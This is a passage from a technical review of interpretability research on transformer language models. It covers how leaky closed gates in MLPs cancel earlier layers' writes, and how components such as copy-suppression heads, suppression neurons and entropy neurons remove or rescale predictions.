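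The MLP would erase or strongly amplify a feature only if the feature lined up with the axes that the MLP damps or amplifies most. Features learned in training may well line up with those axes, but the previous write as a whole mostly doesn't. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 15% of the previous write's squared length lies on axes that the MLP damps by more than 80%, compared with 14% for another token's write and 11% for a random direction. The share on axes that the MLP amplifies is about 30% for all three.

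Dam and Gopalakrishnan also measured how evenly the write is spread over the axes, using the participation ratio. The ratio is 1/Σeᵢ², where eᵢ is the share of the vector's squared length on axis i, so a vector spread equally over N axes has a ratio of N. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ratio is about 1,100 for the previous write, 1,300 for another token's write and 1,350 for a random direction.

This rules out a simple version of propose-and-reject, in which the rejected candidates make up a large part of the write and each lies on one axis of the MLP's Jacobian. If one axis held a fifth of the squared length and the rest were spread like a random vector, the participation ratio would be about 25. If that fifth were divided equally among fifty axes, the ratio would be about 800. For propose-and-reject to hold, the rejected candidates would have to be a smaller part of the write, or each would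 have to be spread over many axes.

A fixed rule that ignored the context could produce the same spread and participation ratio, so neither measurement distinguishes untargeted damping from selective removal.

### A filter for context would also damp other writes

Dam and Gopalakrishnan show that the next layer does not specifically correct the previous layer's write, and that the two peaks are weak evidence for selective removal because another token's write produces a similar pattern. However, propose-and-reject doesn't require a layer to treat the previous write differently from others. A layer could remove every feature that doesn't fit the context, wherever it came from.

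Neither paper works out what such a layer would do to another token's write, but the hypothesis implies a prediction. Suppose the next layer, at "202" in "1,808,202", removes "hundred" and "thousand" and keeps "million". If the write from "bank" in a sentence about a river were added to the same input, a layer that filters by context should also remove features such as "river", because they don't fit in the middle of a number. The previous layer's write at "202" contains at least one feature that fits, so the next layer should damp the write from "bank" more than the write at "202".

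Dam and Gopalakrishnan found this order in all ten models. The MLP damps the token's own previous write least, another token's write more, and a write from another document slightly more still. This result is consistent with selection by context, which would produce the same order, but doesn't prove it. An MLP that amplified whatever was already in a token's stream, including any wrong candidates, would also damp that token's own write less.

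The differences are smaller than we would expect from a strict filter. In the earlier example of five equal features with one wrong, the filter would remove a fifth of the token's own write. If none of the features in another write fitted, it would remove all of that write, so the ratio of the first fraction removed to the second would be 0.2. The lowest ratio measured was 0.83.

How selective the damping could be depends on how well a write from another document fits the context, which neither paper measured. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the damping was 0.263 for the token's own write and 0.296 for a write from another document, a difference of 3.3 percentage points. Suppose a fifth of the token's own write and half of the other write don't fit the context. If selection explains the whole difference, the MLP would damp unfitting features by about 35% and fitting ones by about 24%, so the selection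 would be mild.

But much of what a layer writes, such as the language of the text or the fact that a token is a noun, may fit almost anywhere. If the other write contained only 3.3 percentage points more unfitting content than the token's own write, the same measurements could come from an MLP that removed unfitting features completely and damped the others much less.

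## What in the network produces the cancellation?

In gated models, most of the damping comes from neurons that are nominally switched off. A closed SiLU or GELU gate still lets a little signal through with its sign reversed, and Dam and Gopalakrishnan show that these small leaks together shrink whatever the MLP reads. When they trained the leak out of two models, the cancellation disappeared too. Patrawala and colleagues had earlier considered the normalisation step as a cause and concluded that it couldn't be the whole explanation.

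### Writing into a stream of unknown length

Normalisation removes information about the stream's length from a block's input, but the effect of the block's write depends on that length. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers might therefore learn to write too much, so that their contributions aren't negligible when the stream is long, and that the next layer then removes the excess.

Two reasons have been given for why correcting an overshoot is not enough to explain the cancellation. One is that the next layer doesn't reverse the whole write. This is a weak objection, because a layer correcting an overshoot would remove only the excess.

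Their other reason is that models with different normalisation also show cancellation. Gemma 2 normalises each block's output as well as its input, which should make the stream's length more predictable, yet its neighbouring layers oppose each other more strongly than those of the first Gemma. OLMo 2 normalises the output instead of the input, so its blocks can detect the stream's length, and it still shows the effect. OLMo 2 is an imperfect test, though, because output normalisation largely fixes the size of each write, so a block that detects a long stream can do little to make its write larger.

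GPT-2 and OPT-1.3B are better evidence against this explanation. Both normalise the input to each block, so the stream's length doesn't affect what their blocks compute either, but their neighbouring layers reinforce each other.

### What a closed gate lets through

Take a strengthening neuron, a gated neuron whose output weight points along its linear input weight. For simplicity, let both weights be the same vector u, of length 1, and suppose that the normalised stream contains one unit of u. The neuron then writes the following amount along u:

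| Gate signal | With SiLU | With ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.76 | +2 |
| 1 | +0.73 | +1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 0 |
| −3 | −0.14 | 0 |
| −6 | −0.01 | 0 |

With a gate signal of −1, the neuron removes 27% of the stream's component along u, the direction it reads. If that component were −1 instead of +1, the neuron would write +0.27 along u, so it shrinks the component whether it is positive or negative. The leak is largest at a gate signal of about −1.28 for SiLU and −0.75 for GELU.

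A weakening neuron, whose output weight points against its linear input weight, does the opposite in each state:

| | Gate open | Gate closed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening neuron | Amplifies | Damps slightly |
| Weakening neuron | Damps | Amplifies slightly |

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a typical neuron's linear input weight and output weight are only partly aligned, with a median cosine of 0.365. At a gate signal of −1, a neuron with that cosine would remove about 10% of the direction it reads and also write 0.25 units in a perpendicular direction.

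### From one neuron to the whole MLP

A single neuron has almost no effect on a random direction, because it reads only the small part of that direction that lies along its input weight. But an MLP has thousands of neurons. Suppose that 10,000 closed strengthening neurons each remove 10% of their own direction from a stream with 4,096 dimensions. On average, a random direction overlaps with each neuron's direction by 1/4,096 of its squared length, so in total it loses:

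```
10,000 × 0.1 / 4,096  ≈  0.24
```

These numbers are invented, but the result is close to the average damping of 0.255 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A random direction loses about a quarter of its size, even though no neuron specialises in removing it.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan derive the exact version from the MLP's Jacobian. The average response over all directions is the trace of that matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by the number of dimensions. With D̄ for the average damping and tₖ = gₖ·z for the gate signal of neuron k, and leaving out a remainder of at most 0.0001, the formula is:

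```
D̄ = −κ Σₖ [ φ(tₖ) (w⊙dₖ)·uₖ  +  φ′(tₖ) (uₖ·z) (w⊙dₖ)·gₖ ]

κ = √n / ((n − 1) ‖x′‖)
```

The first term in the brackets is the effect in the example. It multiplies the gate's activation by the overlap between what the neuron reads and what it writes. For a closed strengthening neuron, the activation is negative and the overlap is positive, so the minus sign in front turns their product into damping. The second term accounts for how an added direction can also open or close the gate slightly (φ′ is the slope of the activation function). The factor κ accounts for normalisation and shrinks as the stream's norm grows.

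The researchers checked the formula against direct measurements in 376 layers from sixteen models. The median difference was 0.0002 and the largest was 0.037. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the parts of the sum are:

| Source | Contribution to average damping |
|---|---|
| Closed strengthening neurons | +0.251 |
| Open weakening neurons | +0.010 |
| Closed weakening neurons | −0.003 |
| Open strengthening neurons | −0.029 |
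| Changes in the gates (all neurons) | +0.025 |

Closed gates have more influence than open ones, even though open gates let much more through. Part of the reason is that about four fifths of the gates in this model are closed at a typical token. But that gives a ratio of only about four to one, and closed strengthening neurons contribute nearly nine times as much as open ones. The difference may arise because strengthening neurons are closed more often than others, or because many open gates are only slightly open.

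### The share that comes from closed gates

Across the ten gated models, between 62% and 83% of gates are closed at a token, and between 53% and 91% of the neurons in the middle layers are strengthening. Without the closed-gate terms, the average damping would be close to zero in seven of the models. In the other three, closed gates account for 90% of the damping in Gemma-2B, 77% in Phi-3-mini and 66% in OLMo-1B. Most of the rest comes from weakening neurons whose gates are open.

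These figures describe random directions. For the previous layer's write, Dam and Gopalakrishnan split the measured damping by the same four groups of neurons. The table shows six of the ten models:

| Model | Closed strengthening | Closed weakening | Open strengthening | Open weakening | Total | Share from closed strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.203 | −0.003 | −0.069 | 0.015 | 0.145 | 140% |
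| Mistral-7B | 0.217 | −0.005 | −0.057 | 0.022 | 0.177 | 123% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.290 | −0.003 | −0.033 | 0.021 | 0.276 | 105% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.253 | −0.011 | −0.053 | 0.085 | 0.273 | 93% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.121 | −0.003 | −0.029 | 0.059 | 0.148 | 82% |
| OLMo-1B | 0.227 | −0.012 | −0.012 | 0.115 | 0.318 | 71% |

A group's share of the damping can exceed 100% because other groups amplify the write. In TinyLlama, closed strengthening neurons alone would damp it by 0.203, but open strengthening neurons add back 0.069, so the total damping is less than 0.203.

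In some models, closed strengthening neurons also produce most of the co-writing, which is what the MLP writes along the previous write even when that write is missing from its input. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they supply 0.108 of the total 0.148. Shrinking the older content of the stream can have this effect, because if that content points partly against the previous write, shrinking it moves the stream towards that write. This could be why the gated models with more damping also have more co-writing, a pattern that Dam and Gopalakrishnan leave unexplained.

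The leak also varies from token to token, depending on how many gates are closed and how far below zero they are. In all ten models, the next layer tends to oppose the previous write more at tokens where the leak is larger. The rank correlation is between −0.07 and −0.49 after controlling for position, vector lengths, word frequency, and whether the token is a number or punctuation. At −0.07, the leak explains very little of the difference in opposition between tokens.

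### Strengthening neurons in layers that cancel

Gerstner and Schütze had already found that strengthening neurons are common in the early and middle layers of gated models. They classified the neurons of twelve models by the cosines between each neuron's weights, with a cutoff of ±0.5. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons, and up to half in layers 7 to 11, write along or against a direction they read. More than 80% of these neurons are of a type they call conditional enrichment, in which the output weight points along the linear input weight and the gate weight is roughly perpendicular to both.

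From this, Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early and middle layers build up the representations of concepts. But cancellation is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, where neurons that strengthen what they read should produce reinforcement. This can happen because the weights of these neurons show amplification when the gate is open, and at most tokens the gate is closed.

In the last layers of all twelve models, the median cosine between linear input and output weights turns negative. This may be one reason cancellation fades towards the end of the network, because a weakening neuron amplifies slightly when its gate is closed. Another may be that the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, which makes κ smaller.

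Gerstner and Schütze also describe the sign reversal in a single neuron from the last layer of OLMo-7B, a weakening neuron (they call it a "depletion" neuron) for the word "again". At tokens such as "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, the neuron's gate signal is slightly negative, and it strengthens "again" instead of removing it. They chose neurons they expected to be interpretable, all in the last layers, so this example shows that the reversal can matter to a prediction but not how often it does.

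*Weakening Neurons* (2026), a later paper by Gerstner and three colleagues, introduced the terms "strengthening" and "weakening". According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, it finds that weakening neurons have a strong effect when their gate values are negative. In the table above, closed weakening neurons contribute almost nothing to the damping of the previous write. Both findings can be true, because a neuron can change some predictions considerably without affecting the average damping.

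### Models without gates

A neuron without a gate can hardly damp a direction if it writes along the same direction it reads. When its input rises slightly, its output changes in proportion to the slope of the activation function, whereas a gated neuron's output changes in proportion to the value of the gate's activation. GELU's value is negative for all negative inputs, but its slope is negative only for inputs below −0.75 and never steeper than −0.13, and ReLU's slope is never negative.

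Ungated models can still damp through active neurons whose output weights point against their input weights. These neurons account for all of the average damping in Pythia-160m (0.279), GPT-2 (0.227) and GPT-2 medium (0.140), because the other neurons together slightly amplify. In Pythia-160m, the median cosine between a neuron's input and output weights is −0.362. OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU, has an average damping of only 0.026.

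OLMo-1B has gates, but during training it used both open weakening neurons and closed strengthening neurons to damp earlier layers' output. When its neighbouring layers began to cancel, open weakening neurons supplied nearly all of its average damping (0.109 of 0.112), and closed strengthening neurons supplied 0.008. Later, more of its output weights pointed along the input weights, and the closed neurons' contribution rose to 0.165, while the open neurons' contribution stayed near 0.074. TinyLlama already had mostly strengthening neurons at its first released checkpoint, and closed gates supplied nearly all of its damping before its layers began to cancel.

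Cancellation can therefore develop without leaking gates. Leaking gates also don't always produce it. In gpt-oss-20b, closed strengthening neurons supply all of the average damping, but that average is only 0.063, and neighbouring layers reinforce each other.

### Training the leak out of a model

All of these measurements come from finished models. To test whether the leak causes the cancellation, Dam and Gopalakrishnan changed the gates of Qwen2.5-0.5B while training it on another 249 million tokens. They multiplied the activation of every closed gate by λ, which they lowered from 1 to 0 between 13 and 131 million tokens and then kept at 0. In a control run, they trained the same model on the same batches without changing the gates. They ran both versions three times with the batches in different orders, and did the same experiment once with Llama-3.2-1B.

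| | Damping of previous write | Co-writing | Controlled cosine | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, at the start | 0.336 | 0.208 | −0.184 | 2.685 |
| Control | 0.320 | 0.202 | −0.170 | 2.723 |
| Leak removed | −0.002 | 0.082 | +0.021 | 2.888 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, at the start | 0.497 | 0.275 | −0.222 | 2.531 |
| Control | 0.438 | 0.247 | −0.181 | 2.767 |
| Leak removed | −0.079 | 0.108 | +0.148 | 3.108 |

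In both models, the damping and the cancellation disappeared with the leak but remained in the control runs. The change was gradual in Qwen, where the cosine was −0.143 at λ = 0.67 and −0.082 at λ = 0.22. The attention term was −0.056, almost the same as the control's −0.057.

Both models predicted text less well than their controls. Their loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, was higher by 0.165 nats in Qwen and 0.341 in Llama, so the typical probability of the correct token was about 15% and 29% lower. Qwen's loss was still falling when training ended, so some of its increase may be temporary. Llama's result is harder to interpret because the additional training alone raised the loss of its control run by 0.236 nats.

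Removing the closed side of the gates removed damping and also reduced co-writing by about 60% in both models. The experiment shows that cancellation in these models required the closed side, at least over 118 million tokens without it. It remains unclear which of the closed side's effects the predictions depended on.

### Changing a model without retraining it

A damaged model might stop cancelling simply because it is damaged. This was a problem for Dam and Gopalakrishnan's first attempt, which removed the closed side from every MLP in the ten gated models at inference, without retraining. The average damping fell to within 0.052 of zero, but the loss rose to between 3.9 and 13.3 nats, and the models no longer worked. When they removed a similar amount of activation from open gates instead, the models also broke but kept 63% to 103% of their average damping.

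The next test used a gentler method called CATS, which sets the half of the gate activations closest to zero to zero. Most of the zeroed activations came from closed gates, but they made up only 21% to 36% of the total activation on the closed side. The models kept working, though their loss rose by 0.06 to 0.35 nats. Average damping fell to 74% to 89% of its original value, and the cosine rose by 0.007 to 0.030.

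For comparison, the researchers set open gates to zero at random until the loss was equally bad. The average damping stayed between 98% and 102% of its original value, and the cosine moved by at most 0.008. So worse predictions alone don't explain the change. However, CATS has only a small effect on the cosine because it leaves most of the leak in place.

ReluLLaMA-7B and ProSparse-7B are public versions of Llama-2-7B. Their developers replaced SiLU with ReLU in the gates and trained the models further, on about 5 billion and 34.6 billion tokens respectively. Both have about 11% of the original model's average damping, although their strengthening neurons remain, with median cosines of 0.299 and 0.269, compared with 0.321 in the original. A closed ReLU gate outputs zero, so the weights that damped in Llama-2-7B no longer do.

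The loss is 2.10 and 2.15 in these models, compared with 2.02 in the original. This comparison is harder to interpret than the Qwen experiment because the developers made other changes, such as using different training data and, in ProSparse, adding a penalty that encourages inactive neurons. Llama-2-7B also had little cancellation to begin with.

### Training without the leak from the start

Dam and Gopalakrishnan also trained small models with 51 million parameters from scratch on a billion tokens of text. Two models without the closed side had 32% as much average damping as two ordinary ones, with practically the same loss (3.439 against 3.441 nats). But none of these models cancelled, and even the ordinary ones had an average damping of only about 0.045, roughly a seventh of that in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The experiment is therefore evidence about where damping comes from, but not about cancellation.

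A larger pair, with 125 million parameters and 12 billion tokens of training, didn't cancel either. The controlled cosine was +0.096 with the leak and +0.080 without it. Pythia-160m, which has a similar shape, started to cancel after about as much training. However, the larger pair was trained on the same text about eight times, which may have made a difference.

It is unknown whether a model that never had the leak would learn to cancel through open weakening neurons, as Pythia did. Qwen had not done so by the end of its additional training. Its open weakening neurons contributed 0.043 to the average damping, against 0.030 in the control, far too little to replace the closed gates' contribution.

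The study also covers no model above 8 billion parameters except gpt-oss-20b, on which it ran fewer tests. It doesn't decompose Gemma 2 or OLMo 2, the two models that Patrawala and colleagues used as evidence against the normalisation explanation. Both models normalise what the MLP writes, a step the trace formula doesn't include. Closed gates may well be responsible in these two models too, but the evidence comes from other models. The leak explains the damping but not the co-writing that has to be overcome before neighbouring layers cancel, so it doesn't predict which gated models will show this cancellation.

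### Can a leak be useful?

Patrawala and colleagues ask whether the cancellation is an efficient mechanism or a side effect of the architecture. They suggest that it would look like a side effect if a design with less cancellation reached a lower loss. The small models had almost the same loss with and without the leak, but two runs of each are too few to detect a difference below about 0.01 nats. According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, that is about as large as the advantage of SiLU over ReLU gates that Noam Shazeer reported in 2020 for a somewhat larger model. The higher loss in Qwen doesn't settle the question either, because a network trained with a component usually gets worse when that component is removed, even if a network trained without it would have done equally well.

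There are some signs that training favours damping. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan quadrupled the strength of the closed side in their small models, from half its normal level to twice, average damping rose only by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4. The models partly compensated, although the researchers had planned in writing beforehand to treat a result in this range as inconclusive.

Similarly, closed strengthening neurons in Qwen still contributed 0.144 to the average damping at λ = 0.22, whereas a proportional reduction would have left them contributing about 0.07. OLMo-1B used both methods in turn, which also suggests that the damping may matter more than how the model produces it. None of this is strong evidence, because weights can adjust to a change in the activation function even if the damping itself isn't useful.

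A leak can also depend on context, because the gate does. Suppose a strengthening neuron reads and writes "million", and its gate detects a second comma. In "1,808,202" the gate opens and the neuron adds to "million". "808,202" has only one comma, so the gate may be slightly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts some of any "million" that an earlier layer wrote. This is selective removal by the definition used earlier, even though it comes from a closed gate. With most gates closed at any token, slight subtraction would be the default, and the context would determine which features are strengthened instead.

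The shape of SiLU makes this an awkward way to reject features. If the gate signal measures how well a feature fits the context, the neuron removes the feature most strongly when the fit is slightly poor, at about −1.28, and leaves it almost untouched when the fit is much worse, at −6. Other neurons could make up for this.

Researchers could test whether the leak is selective by studying individual neurons. They would take a strengthening neuron whose linear input represents a known feature, find texts that contain the feature, and compare the gate signal where the feature helps the prediction with the signal where it hurts. If the leak is selective, the gate signal should tend to be slightly below zero where the feature hurts, and either positive or far below zero where it helps. If the distribution of gate signals is the same in both cases, the neuron damps the feature regardless of context.

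## Which known components remove particular content, and which rescale everything?

Language models contain components of both kinds. An attention head in GPT-2 Small lowers the score of one particular word at a time, and some last-layer neurons in many models reduce the model's confidence in every word at once. Researchers have traced both mechanisms to the weights, mostly in small or older models. Even the best-documented selective component responds to whether earlier layers predict a word that already appeared in the text, not to whether that word is wrong.

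### A head that suppresses copied words

The head is L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) in GPT-2 Small, whose twelve layers are numbered 0 to 11. It is the copy-suppressing head that McDougall and colleagues studied. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends back to that earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score.

To see how often this happens, the researchers sampled from the 5% of tokens on which L10H7 affected the model most. They counted a case as copy suppression if one word from the text met three conditions:

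1. It was among the model's ten most likely predictions at that depth.
2. It was among the two tokens to which the head attended most.
3. It was among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most.

All three held in 80% of the sampled cases. The researchers found the model's predictions at that depth with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to an intermediate state of the stream. That matrix has one direction for each vocabulary token, and a token's score depends on how far the normalised stream points along that token's direction.

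The researchers also tested the query-key weights of attention head L10H7, which determine where it attends, on the whole vocabulary without running any text. They gave the head a query made from each word's output direction, as if the earlier layers had predicted only that word, and compared it with a key for every word. For 95.72% of words, the matching key received the highest attention score.

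The head seems to look for a word that the model is predicting, not for a repeat of the current word. It matched words to themselves much less reliably when the researchers built the query from the word's input representation instead of its output direction. This comparison matters because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and output directions, so the head might just have been matching similar vectors.

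The head's value and output weights determine what it writes once it attends to a word. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the word itself was among the ten tokens whose scores fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "that" and "the". On real text, the same was true of 78.24% of token pairs with strong attention between them. The head often suppressed a related form even more than the word itself, such as "prison" after "prisons", so it seems to act on groups of related words.

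### What the 76.9% measures

To estimate how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head does. From what the head wrote in response to each earlier token, they kept only the part that lowered that same token's score. They kept even this only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with its average. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from their original values, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

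```
share explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(whole head averaged)
```

The result was 76.9%. This figure covers only the head's direct effect on the final scores, which is most of what the head does. Replacing the direct effect with an average raised the model's loss by 0.0102, while doing the same to its effects through later layers raised the loss by 0.0016.

The 76.9% figure depends on the measure. The equivalent figure was 82% for L10H7's net effect on loss, but only 45% for the absolute change at each token. When the researchers applied the same restrictions to other heads in the last three layers, many also kept more than half of their KL effect. L10H7 scored highest, but 76.9% would be more impressive if unrelated heads scored close to zero.

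### Suppressing a right answer

L10H7 improves the model's predictions on average, but it makes them worse at almost as many tokens as it makes them better. McDougall and colleagues also studied sentences like "John and Mary went to the store, and Mary gave some milk to", where the next word should be "John". Three heads in layer 9 copy "John" into the prediction, and L10H7 in the next layer partly suppresses it. The model still ranks the correct name first, but by a smaller margin.

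Here one layer adds a candidate prediction and the next partly removes it, even though the candidate is right. The head's rule depends on context, because the same word keeps its score if it hasn't appeared before, but it doesn't depend on whether the copied word is correct. The rule could still produce selective removal in the sense used here if copied predictions are wrong more often than other predictions of the same word. McDougall and colleagues did not measure this, and they don't explain how strongly the head acts in different contexts.

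Ablating the three copying heads led later components to make up for part of the loss. L10H7 and a similar head in layer 11 had less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of this self-repair. Backup heads also contributed. They attend less to a name that earlier heads have already copied, so they copied it more when those heads were gone. The 39% applies only to this task in GPT-2 Small.

GPT-2 is also one of the models in which neighbouring layers reinforce each other on average. A model can therefore contain a head that removes particular words without showing any cancellation between the complete writes of neighbouring layers.

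### Copy suppression in other models

McDougall and colleagues found copy-suppressing heads in Pythia models with more than 6 billion parameters and in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, though the effects in Llama 2 were much weaker. The researchers suggest that larger models spread copy suppression over more heads. On the sentences about names, Llama 2 had no clear division between heads that copy the correct name and heads that suppress it, so it probably solves the task differently.

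In 2026, Dahiya and Blondin identified heads that suppress the repeated name in three fully trained Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Replacing the output of the most important of these heads in each model with its average output reduced the correct name's lead by 2.66, 1.76 and 1.59 respectively. The correct name still led in 78%, 90% and 99% of cases, so other components must contribute too.

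They also copied the head's final weights into the early checkpoint at which each model did worst. This alone produced 35%, 68% and 41% of the improvement each model made between that checkpoint and the end of training. The heads that copied the wrong name were already active at that checkpoint. This fits one of several explanations that McDougall and colleagues suggest for heads like L10H7, which is that they form to correct copying by earlier layers. Dahiya and Blondin found related changes in larger Pythia models, GPT-2 and OLMo, but don't claim the same mechanism is responsible.

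These heads suppress a wrong name, whereas L10H7 suppresses the right one in the same kind of sentence. This doesn't mean they are better at recognising errors, because the repeated name is always wrong in this task, and a head that suppressed every repeated name would look just as selective.

### Erasure in a four-layer model

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a case in which later heads remove almost everything that an earlier head wrote. Their model, GELU-4L, has four layers, ungated MLPs and a stream of 512 dimensions. To follow a write b through the network, they used the projection ratio:

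```
PR(a, b) = a·b / ‖b‖²
```

If a is the stream at a later point, the ratio is the share of b still present there. If a is another component's write, a negative ratio means the component removes that share of b. In the two-dimensional example of "bank", the later write (0, −2) has a ratio of −6/25 = −0.24 with the earlier write (4, 3), and their sum has a ratio of 0.76.

The researchers ran the model on 300 random samples of its training data and tracked the output of L0H2, a head in layer 0, the first layer. The share of this output present was close to 0 before the head wrote, about 1 afterwards, and still about 1 at the end of layer 1. After the attention block in layer 2, it was 0.12. Six of that block's eight heads together removed a median of 90.7% of L0H2's output. The middle half of cases ranged from 70% to 113%, so the six heads sometimes removed more than L0H2 had written.

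To test whether the six heads were responding to L0H2, the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from the input the heads use to compute their value vectors. The heads then almost stopped writing the vector opposite to L0H2's output, and the ratio after the attention block stayed at 0.91. This rules out the possibility that the heads would have written that vector anyway.

### Does the erasure select by content?

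The erasing heads clearly treat L0H2's output differently from the rest of the stream, but they seem to remove it regardless of context. They removed most of it in random samples of web text and code. L0H2's effect on the scores of several words also hardly changed when the researchers gave the head unrelated text, so much of what it writes may be the same at every token.

If L0H2 writes nearly the same output at every position, a later head can easily remove it. An attention head averages value vectors with weights that sum to one, so the later head picks up nearly the same contribution from L0H2 wherever it attends. A fixed output matrix can then reverse that contribution, regardless of the text.

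Janiak and colleagues interpret the result as memory management, Elhage and colleagues' idea that some components clear space in the stream for later ones. This is plausible, but they did not identify which components use L0H2's output before its removal, or test whether later components reuse the cleared direction. In the three-way division used here, the erasure is closest to untargeted damping, because a write that is the same in every context can't be a candidate that fits only some contexts.

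### Why this misleads direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution estimates how much a component contributes to a prediction by applying the model's output matrix to what the component wrote. The estimate leaves out how later layers respond. If they cancel most of what an early head wrote, the method still gives the head and the later layers large, opposite contributions, although the head's net effect is small.

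This happened with L0H2. Janiak and colleagues measured how much the head and its erasers seemed to contribute to the gap in score between the model's two most likely words. The two contributions correlated at −0.70, and on average the erasers cancelled about 61% of what L0H2 seemed to add.

The researchers then wrote prompts designed to expose the error. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model prefers "bottom" to "top", and direct logit attribution attributes much of this preference to L0H2. But when they replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, its attributed contribution stayed about the same, so L0H2 can't have been using the prompt to favor "bottom". The attributed contributions of four other heads changed considerably in the same test, as expected if those heads were using the text.

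Normalisation causes a separate error, because attribution usually treats the final scaling factor as fixed. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared each attention head's attributed contribution in GPT-2 Small with the change in scores when they subtracted that head's output from the final stream. The average error was 49% of the average effect. It fell to zero in a version of the model they retrained to work without normalisation. But neither quantity includes the effects of later layers, so removing normalisation would not correct the error that Janiak and colleagues found.

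Someone studying propose-and-reject could make the same mistake as in the cupboard example. If part of what a layer writes points towards "million" and a later layer always removes that part, attribution will make "million" look like a serious candidate even where it never affects the prediction.

### Suppression neurons near the output

Some MLP neurons lower the scores of a small group of tokens. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, searched for them in 16 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They multiplied each neuron's output weights by the model's output matrix to get its effect on every token in the vocabulary. A suppression neuron has almost no effect on most tokens and a strongly negative effect on a few, while a prediction neuron has a strongly positive effect on a few.

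Prediction neurons appear around the middle of the network and are most common at about 85% of its depth. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers. Lad and colleagues therefore propose a final stage, residual sharpening, in which the model removes obsolete features that would add noise to its prediction.

To test whether later layers sharpen predictions, Lad and colleagues ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the second half of the network made the final predictions more certain, and repeating layers at 80% to 90% of the depth also improved results on some benchmarks. This fits their hypothesis that later layers sharpen predictions by removing features, but layers that strengthened the leading candidate would have the same effect.

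A suppression neuron's weights don't show whether it cancels anything an earlier layer wrote. If no earlier layer has raised a token's score, lowering it further changes almost nothing. In gated models such as Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, the same neuron can lower its tokens' scores in one context and raise them in another, because the weights don't fix the direction of the effect.

Some evidence suggests that context determines when these neurons act. Lad and colleagues trained linear probes on the activity of 32 prediction and suppression neurons to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model itself. So at least some suppression neurons carry information about which endings fit, but the probes don't show whether the neurons use it to remove a wrong ending.

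### Neurons that erase the current token

In *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis describe a more fixed form of removal in Meta's ungated OPT models, which they examined at sizes up to 66 billion parameters. Many neurons in the first half of these networks respond to particular tokens or short sequences. These neurons promote likely next tokens and also tend to remove information about the token that activated them.

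A neuron that responds to one token removes specific content, but by a simple rule. It removes information about that token wherever the token occurs. This may help because most tokens don't immediately repeat. In a model that shares its input and output matrices, the embedding itself raises the current token's score. McDougall and colleagues mention this as another possible reason why suppressing heads form.

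These neurons remove content that comes from the token's embedding, so their output need not oppose the previous layer's. In OPT-1.3B, neighbouring layers reinforce each other more strongly than in any other model in the controlled comparison.

### Lowering every score at once

Entropy neurons are the clearest case of a component that rescales everything. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these last-layer neurons work. Their output weights are unusually large in GPT-2, but they hardly change any token's score directly because they write into a few directions that the output matrix maps almost to zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768.

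What they write still makes the stream longer, and the final normalisation divides the whole stream by its length (strictly, by the standard deviation of its coordinates in GPT-2). If a neuron adds a vector e at right angles to the stream x, and the output matrix ignores e completely, every score changes by the same factor:

```
new score = old score × ‖x‖ / √(‖x‖² + ‖e‖²)
```

If e is three quarters as long as x, the factor is 0.8. The table uses invented scores to compare this rescaling with a component that subtracts 3 from the score of one word, as a copy-suppressing head might.

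| | Scores of words A, B and C | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6, 4, 2 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% |
| All scores multiplied by 0.8 | 4.8, 3.2, 1.6 | 80.5%, 16.2%, 3.3% |
| 3 subtracted from A | 3, 4, 2 | 24.5%, 66.5%, 9.0% |

Both changes make the model less confident in A, but only the subtraction can put B ahead.

To check the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average over 25,600 tokens, once with the normalisation factor free to change and once with it held fixed. Holding it fixed removed much of the effect of six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

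An entropy neuron's activity does depend on context. The researchers repeated 100-token passages and prevented the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small from becoming more active the second time. This lowered the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, by up to 70%. Disabling induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it, reduced the neuron's activity. So copied text can activate both L10H7 and an entropy neuron. L10H7 lowers the score of the copied word, while the entropy neuron lowers the model's confidence whatever the word is.

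This hedging makes correct predictions slightly worse but avoids very large errors when the model is confident and wrong. The neuron therefore improves predictions overall without identifying which candidate is wrong.

Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, an intermediate case. These neurons raise or lower each token's score according to how common the token is in the training data. They affect some tokens more than others, but along one fixed direction that doesn't depend on which tokens fit the text.

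### Later tests of entropy neurons

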